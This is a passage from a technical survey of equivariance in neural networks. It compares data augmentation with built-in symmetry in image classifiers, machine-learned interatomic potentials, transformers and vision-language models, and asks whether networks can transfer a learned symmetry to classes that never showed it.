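A single network that satisfies all of these conditions still falls outside the theorem, because it is one random draw and the theorem covers the average over all draws. For example, the network at (2.5, 1.2) is not invariant unless it is averaged with its partner. A finite ensemble comes closer, but quadrupling the number of networks typically only halves the remaining equivariance error. Even the full average can be wrong about an unfamiliar vase at every angle, just like a network with built-in symmetry.

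*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to networks that learn a probability distribution over their weights. If this distribution starts out symmetric, augmented training keeps it symmetric. This result also holds without augmentation if the data already have the symmetry, even if the symmetry is unknown.

Training an ensemble requires many full training runs. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) studies a substitute that needs only one, in which the weights a network passes through near the end of training are averaged. This averaging usually reduces a network's error. For very wide, well-trained networks, the paper proves that under a condition on the layers, it reduces the part of the error due to broken symmetry by a larger factor than the error as a whole. The paper reports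 the improvement on five image datasets and a molecular classification task. The result is a single network that runs at normal speed but is still only approximately equivariant.

### How equivariant trained networks are

In 2022, it was already clear that ordinary training gives image classifiers a good deal of equivariance. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured 410 of them, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which process image patches without convolution or attention. Their measure starts with a very small transformation gₜ, such as a shift by t pixels. It undoes the expected change on the output and computes how fast the result changes as t moves away from zero:

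d/dt [r(gₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜx)] at t = 0.

This is called a Lie derivative. A classifier's output has no shift to undo, so the derivative is just the change in the output divided by the size of the shift. If a shift of 0.01 pixels changes the score for "cup" by 0.002, the derivative is 0.2 per pixel. Gruver and colleagues squared these values and averaged them over outputs and images. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel expose aliasing that whole-pixel shifts can miss. The measure doesn't directly test large transformations, but two other measures, with shifts of up to 10 pixels, showed similar trends.

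The more accurate classifiers had smaller equivariance errors. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks were no more equivariant to shifts than the other types, although convolution was designed for shifts. All the types contain operations that cause aliasing. Using blurring to repair subsampling reduced the error, but larger models, larger datasets and better training methods often reduced it more. The models differed in many ways at once, so the link between accuracy and equivariance doesn't show that one causes the other.

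Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on rotated MNIST, whose digits appear at all angles. It misclassified 1.14% of the test digits, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's original group-convolutional network and 0.68% for the best equivariant network they listed. A general-purpose network was therefore competitive with specialised ones when its training data covered all the angles.

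More recent measurements mostly confirm that augmentation increases equivariance, though not on every task. *SEIS* (2026) scored how well a network's features preserve geometric information when the image is shifted, rotated, rescaled or sheared. Training on such transformations raised the score from about 0.45 to 0.62. According to *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026), however, the score detects features that move across the image but misses those that change from one channel to another, as the vector features of many equivariant networks do. That study used a different measure on ordinary networks for six tasks, from image recognition to fluid flow prediction. Rotation augmentation made the last layer more equivariant on most tasks, but not on colourising images, perhaps because colour depends more on texture than on position.

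Training data sometimes contain rotated copies without augmentation. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) trained convolutional networks to add fine detail to coarse pictures of turbulent flow through a channel. The networks' equivariance error fell as the number of training samples grew, with or without added rotations, because turbulence produces similar swirls in many orientations. The effect was weaker near the wall, where some orientations are more common than others.

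Learned equivariance is less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on images unlike those in ImageNet, such as tissue samples and photographs of the retina. The increase was about the same for convolutional networks and vision transformers. Developers often adapt networks pretrained on ImageNet to medical images, but a low equivariance error on everyday photographs does not show that such a network will treat a rotated tissue sample consistently.

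## Is it still worth building symmetry into large models?

Augmentation leaves a small equivariance error, and whether it matters depends on its size relative to the model's other errors. In a large model trained on a lot of data, it could be too small to notice, and building in the symmetry would then only restrict the design. Models of atoms are a good test because the physical laws that govern atoms have exact symmetries, and researchers have built large models with and without built-in symmetry.

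To simulate a molecule or a crystal, a program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step, and repeats this many thousands of times. Quantum mechanics gives accurate forces, but the calculation is slow. A machine-learned interatomic potential learns from such calculations to predict a structure's total energy from the positions and elements of its atoms. The force on an atom depends on how steeply the energy falls as the atom moves in each direction. Shifting, rotating or reflecting the whole structure doesn't change its energy, and neither does swapping two atoms of the same element in the list. The forces rotate with the structure. If a network's predicted energy is exactly invariant, the forces derived from it are exactly equivariant, because the slopes of an invariant function rotate with its input.

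### How many copies each symmetry needs

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how hard each symmetry is to learn by counting the transformed copies of a structure that training would need. They assumed that the energy can change substantially when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström (Å), roughly a tenth the length of a short chemical bond, so neighbouring copies should be about that far apart.

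| Symmetry | What the estimate counts | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion (every atom moves to the opposite side of the centre) | The original and its inverted image | 2 |
| Rotation | Points 0.1 Å apart on a sphere of radius 4 Å | about 20,000 |
| Translation, repeating crystal | Points 0.1 Å apart in a box 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Translation, anything else | Points 0.1 Å apart in unlimited space | no limit |
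| Reordering | Possible orders of 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, about 3 × 10³² |

The estimate for rotation follows a single neighbour 4 Å away. That neighbour can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 Å², and each copy covers 0.01 Å², which gives about 20,000 copies. But a rotation can also turn the surroundings about the line to that neighbour. Steps of 0.1 Å around a circle of radius 4 Å would multiply the count by about 250, to 5 million, which is more than the figure for shifts in a crystal. Real training needs far fewer copies, because large datasets already contain similar surroundings in many orientations.

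The number of copies is therefore only part of why researchers treat rotation differently from translation. A network trained only on coordinates between 0 and 10 Å has no examples between 10 and 20 Å, whereas rotations repeat after a full turn. Translation symmetry also takes almost no extra computation to build in, since the network can take the differences between atoms' positions as input. Reordering symmetry is infeasible to learn from copies, but summing the contributions of neighbouring atoms builds it in with similarly little computation. Exact rotation symmetry usually requires vector or tensor features, which take more computation, so learning it from data can be a reasonable trade. Almost all current models build in translation and reordering symmetry, and several leave out rotation. Others build in rotation but learn inversion, which needs only one extra copy.

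Training on transformed copies doesn't help with every physical law. Some models predict forces directly instead of computing them from the energy, which makes them two to three times faster. These forces need not match the slope of any energy function, so atoms in a simulation can gain energy without any physical source. Bigi and colleagues know of no simple way to teach energy conservation with transformed copies, and they recommend predicting forces directly mainly in the first stage of training.

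Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) explain in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* when averaging over a finite number of rotated copies gives exact symmetry. Suppose an output varies with the input's angle θ as cos²θ, which averages ½ over the full circle. With random angles, halving the typical error of this average takes four times as many copies. But the angles 0°, 120° and 240° give 1, ¼ and ¼, which average exactly ½. Such a set of points is called a quadrature rule, and it is exact for polynomials up to a certain degree. For rotations in three dimensions, the number of points grows at least with the cube of the degree, so doubling the degree takes about eight times as many copies. Transformers aren't polynomials of a fixed degree, so averaging over a finite set of rotations still leaves some error.

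### The case for building rotation in

NequIP (Batzner and colleagues, 2022) became the standard evidence for built-in equivariance. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reproduces NequIP's learning curves for liquid water. Versions with directional features had lower force errors than a version with only invariant features, and their errors fell faster as the training set grew.

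These curves show that it helps to carry directions through the layers, much as Cohen and Welling found when they discarded orientations too early. They don't compare built-in symmetry with learned symmetry, because the version with invariant features is also exactly symmetric. Creed and colleagues report that the advantage of carrying directions often disappears when the networks have equally many parameters, but Sargsyan and Hsu (2026), in *Position*, cite the NequIP paper for the opposite claim, that equivariant networks do dramatically better at equal size.

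*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* provides a direct measurement of rotational symmetry in 64 pretrained models. For each of ten elements, the test takes a cluster of 13 atoms and rotates it in eight random ways. It records how much the predicted energy changes, and how far the forces on the rotated cluster differ from the rotated original forces. It then divides the average energy change by 0.001 electronvolts (eV) and the average force mismatch by 0.001 eV/Å, and adds the results to get d. The score is

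S = e^(−d).

A perfectly equivariant model has d = 0 and a score of 1. The score falls to 0.90 at d = 0.1, 0.37 at d = 1, and 0.00005 at d = 10.

Models from the MACE, GRACE and NEP families, which have rotational symmetry built in, scored almost exactly 1.000, and NequIP models scored 0.997. The PET, ORB and AllScAIP families, which have to learn the symmetry, scored 0.000. Other models fell in between, such as the two versions of MatterSim at 0.90 and 0.82. Part of the difference comes from rounding, since many of the models calculate with fewer digits than MACE does.

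A model can score close to zero even if rotation causes only a small mismatch in its forces. One fine-tuned model in the study had an average force error of 0.055 eV/Å on new structures. If a model's force mismatch under rotation were a fifth of that, it would score about 0.00002. The test can detect asymmetries much smaller than a model's ordinary errors, so its scores are a poor measure of accuracy. The Lennard-Jones formula, a simple textbook expression for the energy between two atoms, scored 1.000 even though it describes real materials poorly.

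Exact symmetry also does not guarantee a stable simulation. In the study, one MACE model was fine-tuned on a thin layer of molybdenum disulfide with all its weights free to change. It had the lowest force error of three fine-tuned versions and kept its rotational symmetry. But in a simulation of a sulfur crystal at 300 kelvin, it heated the crystal to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The fine-tuning had damaged parts of the model that symmetry does not protect.

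Inversion should be the easiest symmetry to learn, but many models have not learned it exactly. The study compared the predicted stress (the internal forces that stretch or shear a crystal) for a crystal and its inverted image. Models without built-in mirror symmetry often scored low, with 0.03 for PET-MAD-S and 0.13 to 0.18 for the UMA family. This test is also strict, since a score of 0.03 for a single crystal means that the asymmetric part is about 0.35% of the stress. But even a small false shear can slowly tilt the crystal in a long simulation, because it always pushes the same way. Averaging the stress over the crystal and its inverted image removes the asymmetric part exactly but doubles the computation.

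### The case for learning rotation

AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, dropped the strict equivariance of earlier versions. For interatomic potentials, the best-documented example is PET, the Point-Edge Transformer, which learns rotation and inversion symmetry from augmented data. Bigi and colleagues trained a version with 730 million parameters and tested it on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for finding stable crystals. It scored 0.924 at identifying them (1 is perfect), and eSEN, the best open equivariant model, scored 0.925. On crystal vibrations, PET had the lowest error of the five models compared, 0.119 against 0.125 for NequIP and 0.170 for eSEN. Bigi and colleagues averaged PET's outputs over a grid of rotations for these tests, but the averaging significantly affected only the comparison of atom positions.

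Bigi and colleagues also trained a smaller PET on SPICE, a collection of molecules. It had the lowest energy error on all seven parts of the test set and the lowest force error on five. Training took three times as many passes through the data as eSEN's, but each pass took less computation, so they estimate that the two needed about the same total. PET also offered a very good combination of speed and accuracy when running. These comparisons show that a model can be among the most accurate without built-in rotational symmetry, but they don't isolate the effect of symmetry, since the models also differ in size, architecture and training.

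In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much of PET's error comes from broken symmetry. They expressed the equivariance error as a standard deviation over all rotations of a structure. The median ratio of this error to the prediction error was 10% for energies, 26% for stresses and 31% for directly predicted forces. Because the equivariance error and the remaining error add as squares, eliminating the equivariance error in the forces would lower their total error by only about 5%.

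A small asymmetry can still change a result. Bigi and colleagues give the example of titanium in a body-centred cubic arrangement, which is unstable at low temperature. The perfectly symmetric crystal is like a ball balanced on top of a hill, with no net force on it, so a program searching for the nearest low-energy structure leaves it there if it uses an equivariant model. PET's slight asymmetry pushed the crystal off balance, and it slid into a different arrangement. Averaging over rotations only delayed the slide, but removing the force components that break the crystal's symmetry prevented it.

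Moving away from an unstable structure can be useful when someone is looking for a stable one, but it is a problem when they want to study the symmetric structure itself. In simulations of moving atoms, giving the model a new random rotation at every step can avoid a systematic bias with almost no extra computation.

### What each approach has trouble representing

Augmentation does not guarantee that a network can learn how an output should rotate. Domina and colleagues trained PET on a part of the electron density with a very fine directional pattern, of order 8. (A pattern of order 1 has one direction, like an arrow, and higher orders vary more finely with direction.) After 2,000 passes through the data, the prediction error had not improved. The equivariance error had fallen, but only because the network was predicting zero everywhere, which is perfectly equivariant. PET's inputs were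 distances and vectors, which contain only orders 0 and 1. Adding input patterns up to order 2 didn't help, but the same network learned the task when given patterns up to order 4 or 8.

In another test, PET had to predict a quantity that changes sign when a molecule is mirrored. The data were distorted copies of a small molecule that has left- and right-handed forms. PET made no progress for about 120 passes through the data, then learned the quantity quickly. Computing it requires combining at least three vectors, which PET had to learn to do.

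Equivariant networks can have a similar problem because they usually limit the order of their features to save computation. If an atom is at the centre of a square of four neighbours, the arrows from the atom to its neighbours add up to zero, so a network that only has this sum cannot tell how the square is turned. Features of order 2 and 3 cancel in the same way, so the network needs order 4. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, point out that atoms with six evenly arranged neighbours in three dimensions also need order 4, and that many equivariant networks stop below it.

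Abbott and colleagues tested this on gold, where the surroundings of each atom have nearly the same symmetry. They fitted MACE models to the electronic structure of one 64-atom sample and tested them on 99 others. The models generalized well on the parts of the output whose order their features included directly. They could also fit some higher orders by multiplying features together, but on new samples their predictions for those orders were often no better than predicting zero. Although exact equivariance ruled out wrongly rotated answers, the limit on feature order also ruled out many correct ones.

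PET has no such limit. In the same work, it matched or outperformed published models on several directional properties, including how molecules respond to electric fields, with less computation. Larger versions had smaller prediction errors and smaller equivariance errors.

Equivariance is also requiring less computation. Lysogorskiy and colleagues review faster exact methods for multiplying tensor features. Up to the highest orders used in practice, the measured running time of these methods grows only as about the square of the highest order. They see no evidence that computing demands still require giving up exact rotational symmetry, but they accept that an unconstrained network may be easier to train.

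### What happens as models and data grow

A scaling study trains models of many sizes to see how error falls as computation or data increase, whereas leaderboards mostly compare finished models. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, did this for an ordinary transformer and a similar one with built-in equivariance to shifts, rotations and reflections. Both models predicted how simulated rigid objects move and collide. They also treated the pieces of each object as an unordered set, so even the ordinary transformer had symmetry to reordering built in.

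For a computing budget of C operations, the lowest errors followed these curves:

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

Across budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary transformer's. Based on these curves, the ordinary transformer would need roughly 10 to 20 times as much computation to reach the same error. Its error falls slightly faster as computation increases, which narrows the ratio between the two errors from about 2.3 to 1.8 across the range, but the curves' exponents are uncertain enough that this could be chance.

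The practical advantage may be smaller, because Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and the equivariant model used the hardware less efficiently. They also make no claim about computation on the scale of the largest language models at the time, which used about a million times the most computation used in the study.

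The best way to use extra computation also differed between the two networks. With ten times as much computation, the ordinary transformer should be about twice as large and train on five times as much data, while the equivariant one should be almost five times as large and train on only twice as much. A comparison that gives both networks the same size or the same amount of training can therefore favour one of them by accident.

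In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues held the amount of computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, the equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap when training repeated each example thousands of times, since every repetition could show a new orientation. With enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still did better. This contradicts the common expectation that built-in symmetry matters only when data are scarce.

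Later results don't settle the question. Gerhartz and colleagues compared their equivariant, locally canonicalised networks with networks trained using data augmentation on molecular data. The equivariant networks improved faster as the data grew, but the augmented ones had smaller errors when there was little data. But Abbott and colleagues cite work in which the benefit of built-in physics shrinks or reverses as models and datasets grow. Creed and colleagues consider scaling laws less explored for interatomic potentials than for language models, and they say the field is still debating whether to build in equivariance or learn it.

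## Can a network learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to others?

Built-in symmetry and augmentation both require someone to specify the transformation in advance. This would be unnecessary if an ordinary network could learn a symmetry from classes that show it fully and apply it to the rest. A child handles toys in every orientation but sees heavy furniture in only a few, yet we still expect the child to recognise a chair lying on its side. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2025) asked whether networks can do the same.

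### One digit that is never upright

Perin and Deny rotated every MNIST digit to evenly spaced angles, for example eight angles 45° apart. They then removed all upright images of one digit, such as the 5, from the training data, leaving the 5 at the other seven angles and the other nine digits at all eight. They tested whether the network could recognise upright 5s, and repeated the experiment for each of the ten digits.

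They trained three standard types of network: a multilayer perceptron (in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer), a convolutional network and a small vision transformer. With eight angles, all three did about as well on new images of the trained kinds as on the training images, but considerably worse on the missing pose. Some networks suddenly start to generalize long after fitting their training data, an effect known as grokking. These three showed no such improvement after more than 1,000 passes through the data.

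Accuracy on the missing pose rose with the number of angles, and with enough angles the networks succeeded. Perhaps they learned what rotation is once the steps were fine enough, but a simpler explanation is that the missing pose was closer to the training images. The nearest training images of a 5 are 45° from upright with eight angles but would be only 10° away with 36, and a slightly tilted 5 looks like an upright one. Perin and Deny derived a formula for the error that helps to decide between these explanations.

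### A formula for the error

The formula is about kernel regression, a method that predicts from similarity alone. It starts with a function k that gives the similarity of any two inputs. Each training example xⱼ gets a weight αⱼ, and the prediction for an input x is

f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(xⱼ, x), summed over the training examples.

Kernel regression chooses its weights so that the prediction is exactly right for every training example. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that an infinitely wide network, trained in a standard way, behaves like kernel regression. Two inputs count as similar if correcting the network on one also changes its output on the other. The architecture determines these similarities, and training doesn't change them in an infinitely wide network.

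Suppose two digits, A labeled +1 and B labeled −1, each appear in training both upright and upside down. We can arrange the four images in a ring in the order A upright, B upright, A upside down, B upside down. If the similarity of two images depends only on how far apart they are on the ring, the first row of the similarity table K could be, for example, (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), and each later row is the previous one shifted by one place.

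Multiplying certain lists of numbers by K only rescales them, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. On a ring, these lists are waves. The highest-frequency wave is the alternating list t = (1, −1, 1, −1), which is also the list of correct labels. Its eigenvalue is λₐ.

Now remove the upright A from training. Its correct label is 1, and the method predicts 1 − ε, so ε is the error. The error follows in four steps:

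1. Let y be the list of labels with the prediction in the missing place. Then y = t − εe, where e has a 1 in the missing place and zeros elsewhere.
2. Kernel regression gives y = Kα. The missing image is not a training example, so its weight in α is zero. The list K⁻¹y therefore has a zero in the missing place.
3. In that place, K⁻¹t has the value 1/λₐ, because K⁻¹ divides the alternating list by its eigenvalue.
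4. In the same place, K⁻¹e has the value of a diagonal entry of K⁻¹. All places on the ring are alike, so the diagonal entries are all equal, and each is the mean of 1/λ over all eigenvalues λ.

So 1/λₐ − ε × mean(1/λ) = 0, which gives

ε = (1/λₐ) / mean(1/λ).

The same steps work for any number of angles. Perin and Deny also derived a more complicated version for any finite group. The table shows the formula's results for two sets of similarities.

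| | Similarities 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 | Similarities 1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Eigenvalue of (1, 0, −1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalue of (0, 1, 0, −1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalue of (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Mean of the four inverses | 1.99 | 1.36 |
| Error ε | 2.51 | 0.67 |
| Prediction 1 − ε | −1.51 | 0.33 |

In the first column, the upright A is more similar to B (0.5) than to its upside-down copy (0.2). This can happen with real digits, since an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4. The prediction is negative, so the method assigns the image to class B. In the second column, the upright A is more similar to its upside-down copy than to B, and the method picks the right class. The error is still 0.67, but any error below 1 leaves the prediction on the correct side of zero.

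### Neighbours instead of rotation

Training included B at both angles in both columns, so the data contained a complete example of the symmetry. That example didn't help in the first column, because B affects the prediction only through its similarity to the images of A. The calculation doesn't use the fact that the two images of B differ by the same half turn as the two images of A. Four images unrelated by rotation would give the same prediction if they had the same labels and similarities.

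The error shrinks when the two classes are further apart or the angles are closer together. Both changes make the missing image relatively more similar to training images of its own class, which supports the simpler explanation for the success with many angles.

Real digits don't form such a regular ring, so Perin and Deny averaged the similarities of all images the same number of places apart. They admit that nothing justifies this step in advance. But with eight rotations of each digit, the error predicted by the formula closely followed the exact error of kernel regression across many pairs of digits and roughly matched the errors of trained networks of ordinary width.

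They then extended the formula to all ten digits, with 13 handwritten examples of each, by averaging over pairs. As they added angles, the formula's predicted accuracy and a trained perceptron's accuracy rose gradually and similarly. If the perceptron had at some point learned the symmetry itself, its accuracy should have diverged from the prediction, because the formula does not account for such a step.

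### When the architecture matches the symmetry

A network with built-in invariance gives an image and its half turn the same output whatever its weights are, so their similarity is 1. With the similarity between A and B held at 0.5, as in the first column, raising the similarity between the two copies of A, and between the two copies of B, from 0.2 to 0.99 reduces the error from 2.51 to 0.02. As this similarity approaches 1, the two middle eigenvalues approach zero, their inverses grow without limit, and the error goes to zero, so the formula agrees with the exact guarantee.

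Perin and Deny checked this with digits shifted sideways in an image that wraps around. A convolutional network that averages over all positions at the end had zero error on the missing position, up to rounding. A network with equally equivariant convolutions but a fully connected last layer did not generalize well, because that layer has separate weights for each position. Jansson and Lindeberg's combining layer failed for the same reason, since it has separate weights for each scale channel.

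The network that averages over positions isn't guaranteed to work on rotated digits, but its errors were remarkably low. Perin and Deny suspect that rotated copies of a digit share small local patterns, which the network can detect wherever they occur. A version with non-overlapping filters misclassified some pairs.

### Networks outside the theory

The theory has three main limits. It assumes infinite width, so the similarities stay fixed during training. The experiments that support it use small datasets of simple digits, and it covers only supervised training, in which the network learns from labels. Perin and Deny don't rule out that deeper networks, larger image collections or different starting weights could lead to features that capture the symmetry.

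*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of ordinary convolutional networks, found a similar failure when examples were scarce rather than missing. The researchers used handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, the largest with 4,828 training images and the smallest with five. They rotated every image randomly in one version of the dataset, and varied the background brightness or stroke thickness in two others. They then measured how much a network's class probabilities changed when they transformed a test image again.

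For all three transformations, the networks were much less invariant on the small classes. Showing the small classes more often in training helped somewhat, but this repeated the same few images without adding new angles. The trend remained when every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies of them. So the networks learned the invariance largely class by class.

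Zhou and colleagues partly solved this with a second network that learned from the data to produce the transformations, without using class labels. They used this network to augment the small classes, which made the classifier more invariant on them. This worked for brightness and stroke thickness. They didn't try rotation, because they knew of no network of this type that had learned it.

### How a transformer comes to represent a symmetry

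Networks can learn a symmetry more easily when every class shows it. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify point clouds, using a limited number of transformed copies of each object. The transformers learned shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale from few copies. Combinations of these were harder to learn on a set of everyday objects. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching an object in one direction, needed many more copies and still gave lower accuracy.

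When training included only small shifts, rotations or changes of scale, the transformers also remained largely invariant to larger ones. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately before pooling, did little better than guessing on large shifts.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues looked inside the trained transformers and found a different mechanism for each symmetry:

- **Rotation and reflection.** Attention compares points through products of their coordinates. In the simplest case this is the inner product, which rotation preserves. For example, (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the inner product 2, and after a quarter turn (0, 2) and (−1, 1) do too. The trained networks' attention hardly changed when the input turned.
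- **Shifts.** Attention often concentrated on a single landmark point, and its output tended to point in the opposite direction to the features it was added to. This fits a network that subtracts the landmark's position from every point, leaving relative positions that a shift doesn't change.
- **Scale.** Transformers contain a normalisation step that subtracts the mean of a feature's numbers and divides by their spread. It turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Transformers also carry an unnormalised copy of each feature past this step, but the trained networks made the attention output much larger than that copy, so the copy had little effect.

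Products of coordinates and normalisation are standard parts of a transformer, so training only had to adjust operations that already suit these symmetries. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why transformers trained with augmentation do well in the sciences, where the same symmetries are common. But since they augmented every class, their results don't show that a transformer can learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to others.

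### Large pretrained models

The held-out-pose test is hard to run on a large pretrained model because it requires control over which poses of each class are in the training data. Studies of such models instead compare familiar and unfamiliar material, or look for pose information in the models' features.

In one test in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026), six vision-language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, had to decide whether two images showed the same character at different sizes. All six were right more than 95% of the time on English letters, but only 74% to 83% of the time on characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. Guessing would give 50%. When the two images were identical, five of the six models got at least 96% right on the same scripts, so most of the difficulty came from the change in size. This fits the idea that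 models learn invariance for familiar classes without fully transferring it to unfamiliar ones. However, some images were shrunk to a tenth of their size, which may remove more of the distinguishing detail in unfamiliar characters than in English letters.

The rotation results fit this idea less well. The models had to decide whether rotating the first image could produce the second. Gemini-2.5-Pro recognised 79% of the true rotations of printed English letters and 55% of those in the 50 scripts. But GPT-5.2 did better on the 50 scripts (70%) than on the English letters (53%). All six models named rotated animals and objects almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence of invariance because the prompt also included the unrotated picture.

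A model that answers wrongly may still have the information it needs. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed 12 vision-language models two views of an object that had turned about its vertical axis and asked whether the turn was small, medium or large. The models' average accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 53.1%.

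For three of the models, Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the internal features that the model uses to produce its answer. The classifiers scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' own answers on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). When the researchers decoded such information from the image features and gave it to the models as text, average accuracy over eight rotation tasks rose by 7.9 to 12.6 percentage points.

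The training method also seems to matter. In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on features from pretrained vision transformers to tell whether a pair of images showed the same object from two viewpoints or an object and its mirror image. Features from CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and from DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn without labels, worked better than those from a transformer trained on category labels. In the middle layers of the largest DINO models, the features of a block figure traced a circle as the figure made a full turn.

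One possible explanation is that training on category labels rewards a network for discarding pose. But learning without labels is not enough, because a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images failed at every layer. Only the largest DINOv3 model had useful features for block figures turned freely in three dimensions. Mason and colleagues trained their classifier on thousands of rotated pairs for each task, so their results show that the features contain pose information, which a network would need to transfer a symmetry, but not that any of these networks transfers one by itself.

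### Learning the transformation as a separate component

Ordinary training only gives the network a label for each image. If it also includes pairs of images that differ by a known transformation, the network can learn the transformation itself. Dinh and Deny (2026), in *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, tested this on rotated and shifted digits. An encoder E turns an image into a code of 70 numbers, and a matrix M, called a latent operator, represents one step of the transformation, such as a rotation by 36°. If an image x is turned by k steps, its code should be

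E(x turned by k steps) = Mᵏ E(x).

This is the equivariance equation with a learned action on the code. During training, the network gets two rotated copies of a digit and the number of steps each was turned. It applies M⁻¹ to each code once per step to return it to a standard pose, and training penalises any difference between the two results. A classifier learns to identify the digit from the standard-pose code.

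The advantage is that M can be applied more times in a row than it was in training. The training images were turned by at most two steps, or 72°, in either direction. Applying M five times represents a half turn, which no training image showed.

For shifts, one step was 2 pixels and training covered at most 4 pixels in either direction, in images that wrap around. Dinh and Deny placed the digits on random checkerboards and left out the 9 because it resembles a rotated 6. They compared a learned M with a fixed one that moves the numbers in the code around in cycles of the correct length. At test time, the network either received the number of steps or had to infer it. It did so by canonicalising the code instead of the image, trying every possible number of steps and choosing the one whose resulting code was closest to one of 2,000 reference codes in the standard pose.

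The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, at any angle or shift outside the training range.

| Transformation | No operator | Fixed, steps given | Fixed, steps inferred | Learned, steps given | Learned, steps inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 25.2 | 95.6 | 85.8 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| Vertical shift | 13.6 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 91.3 |
| Horizontal shift | 28.3 | 92.3 | 89.6 | 83.6 | 71.7 |

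Without an operator, the network scored 74% to 79% at the trained angles and only 25% to 32% at the others. With an operator, accuracy on rotated digits was nearly the same at all angles, and most of the remaining errors came from inferring the wrong angle. The learned operator was less reliable for horizontal shifts, where its accuracy with inferred steps fell from at least 92% in the training range to 71.7% at the largest shift. A slightly inaccurate M could cause this drop, because its errors can add up each time the network applies it.

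Training also helped the learned operator M by encouraging it to return every code to its starting point after 70 steps. The true cycles are 10 steps for rotation and 14 for shifts, and 70 is a multiple of both. Dinh and Deny say only that 70 is much larger than the true cycle and didn't have to be tailored to it. If the number were 71, the only matrix that could meet this condition and also repeat every 10 or 14 steps would be the identity, which leaves every code unchanged. The experiments don't show how well the method works with a number that isn't a multiple of the true cycle.

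Another experiment tested the method on combinations of shifts absent from training, which included horizontal shifts and vertical shifts but never both at once. The network had a separate operator for each direction and undid the two shifts one after the other. Accuracy stayed high for most combinations, whereas without operators it fell quickly outside the training range. With 14 positions in each direction, training on every combination would require 196 positions, while training on separate shifts requires at most 28.

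These experiments limited all digits to the same range of transformations, so they test extrapolation to new angles and shifts rather than transfer between classes. According to Perin and Deny, related methods that learn from pairs of images have to some extent generalized transformations such as 3D rotations to new classes.

Rotation in depth is harder because it reveals parts of the object that the first picture didn't show. In *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder to turn a picture into a three-dimensional grid, using 50,000 pairs of views of ten-cube figures. During training, the network rotates the grid from the first view's pose to the second's and has to reconstruct the second picture. After training, it can produce new views of a figure from a single picture. The encoder learned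 without 3D models of the figures, but the designers specified how the grid rotates, so the network learned only where to apply that symmetry.

Dinh and Deny write that nobody has yet shown latent operators to work on large, complex datasets for transformations outside the training range. A single linear layer was enough to encode flat digits, but it is unclear how many layers are needed for more complicated transformations, or what mathematical form their operators should take. There is also no theory of how accurate a learned operator remains beyond its training range.

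## How do we know which symmetry to impose, and what does a wrong one cost?

A printed 6 becomes a 9 after a half turn, so a network that is invariant to half turns can't read both correctly. The same symmetry does no harm when the network reads a 0, which looks the same upside down. An upside-down 4 isn't a digit, so a collection of upright digits contains none.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) named these three cases. Let x be an input that occurs in the data, and let g be a transformation from the group to which the model is equivariant.

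- The equivariance is *correct* if gx also occurs and its correct output is the matching transformation of the correct output for x.
- It is *incorrect* if gx occurs but has some other correct output.
- It is *extrinsic* if gx never occurs.

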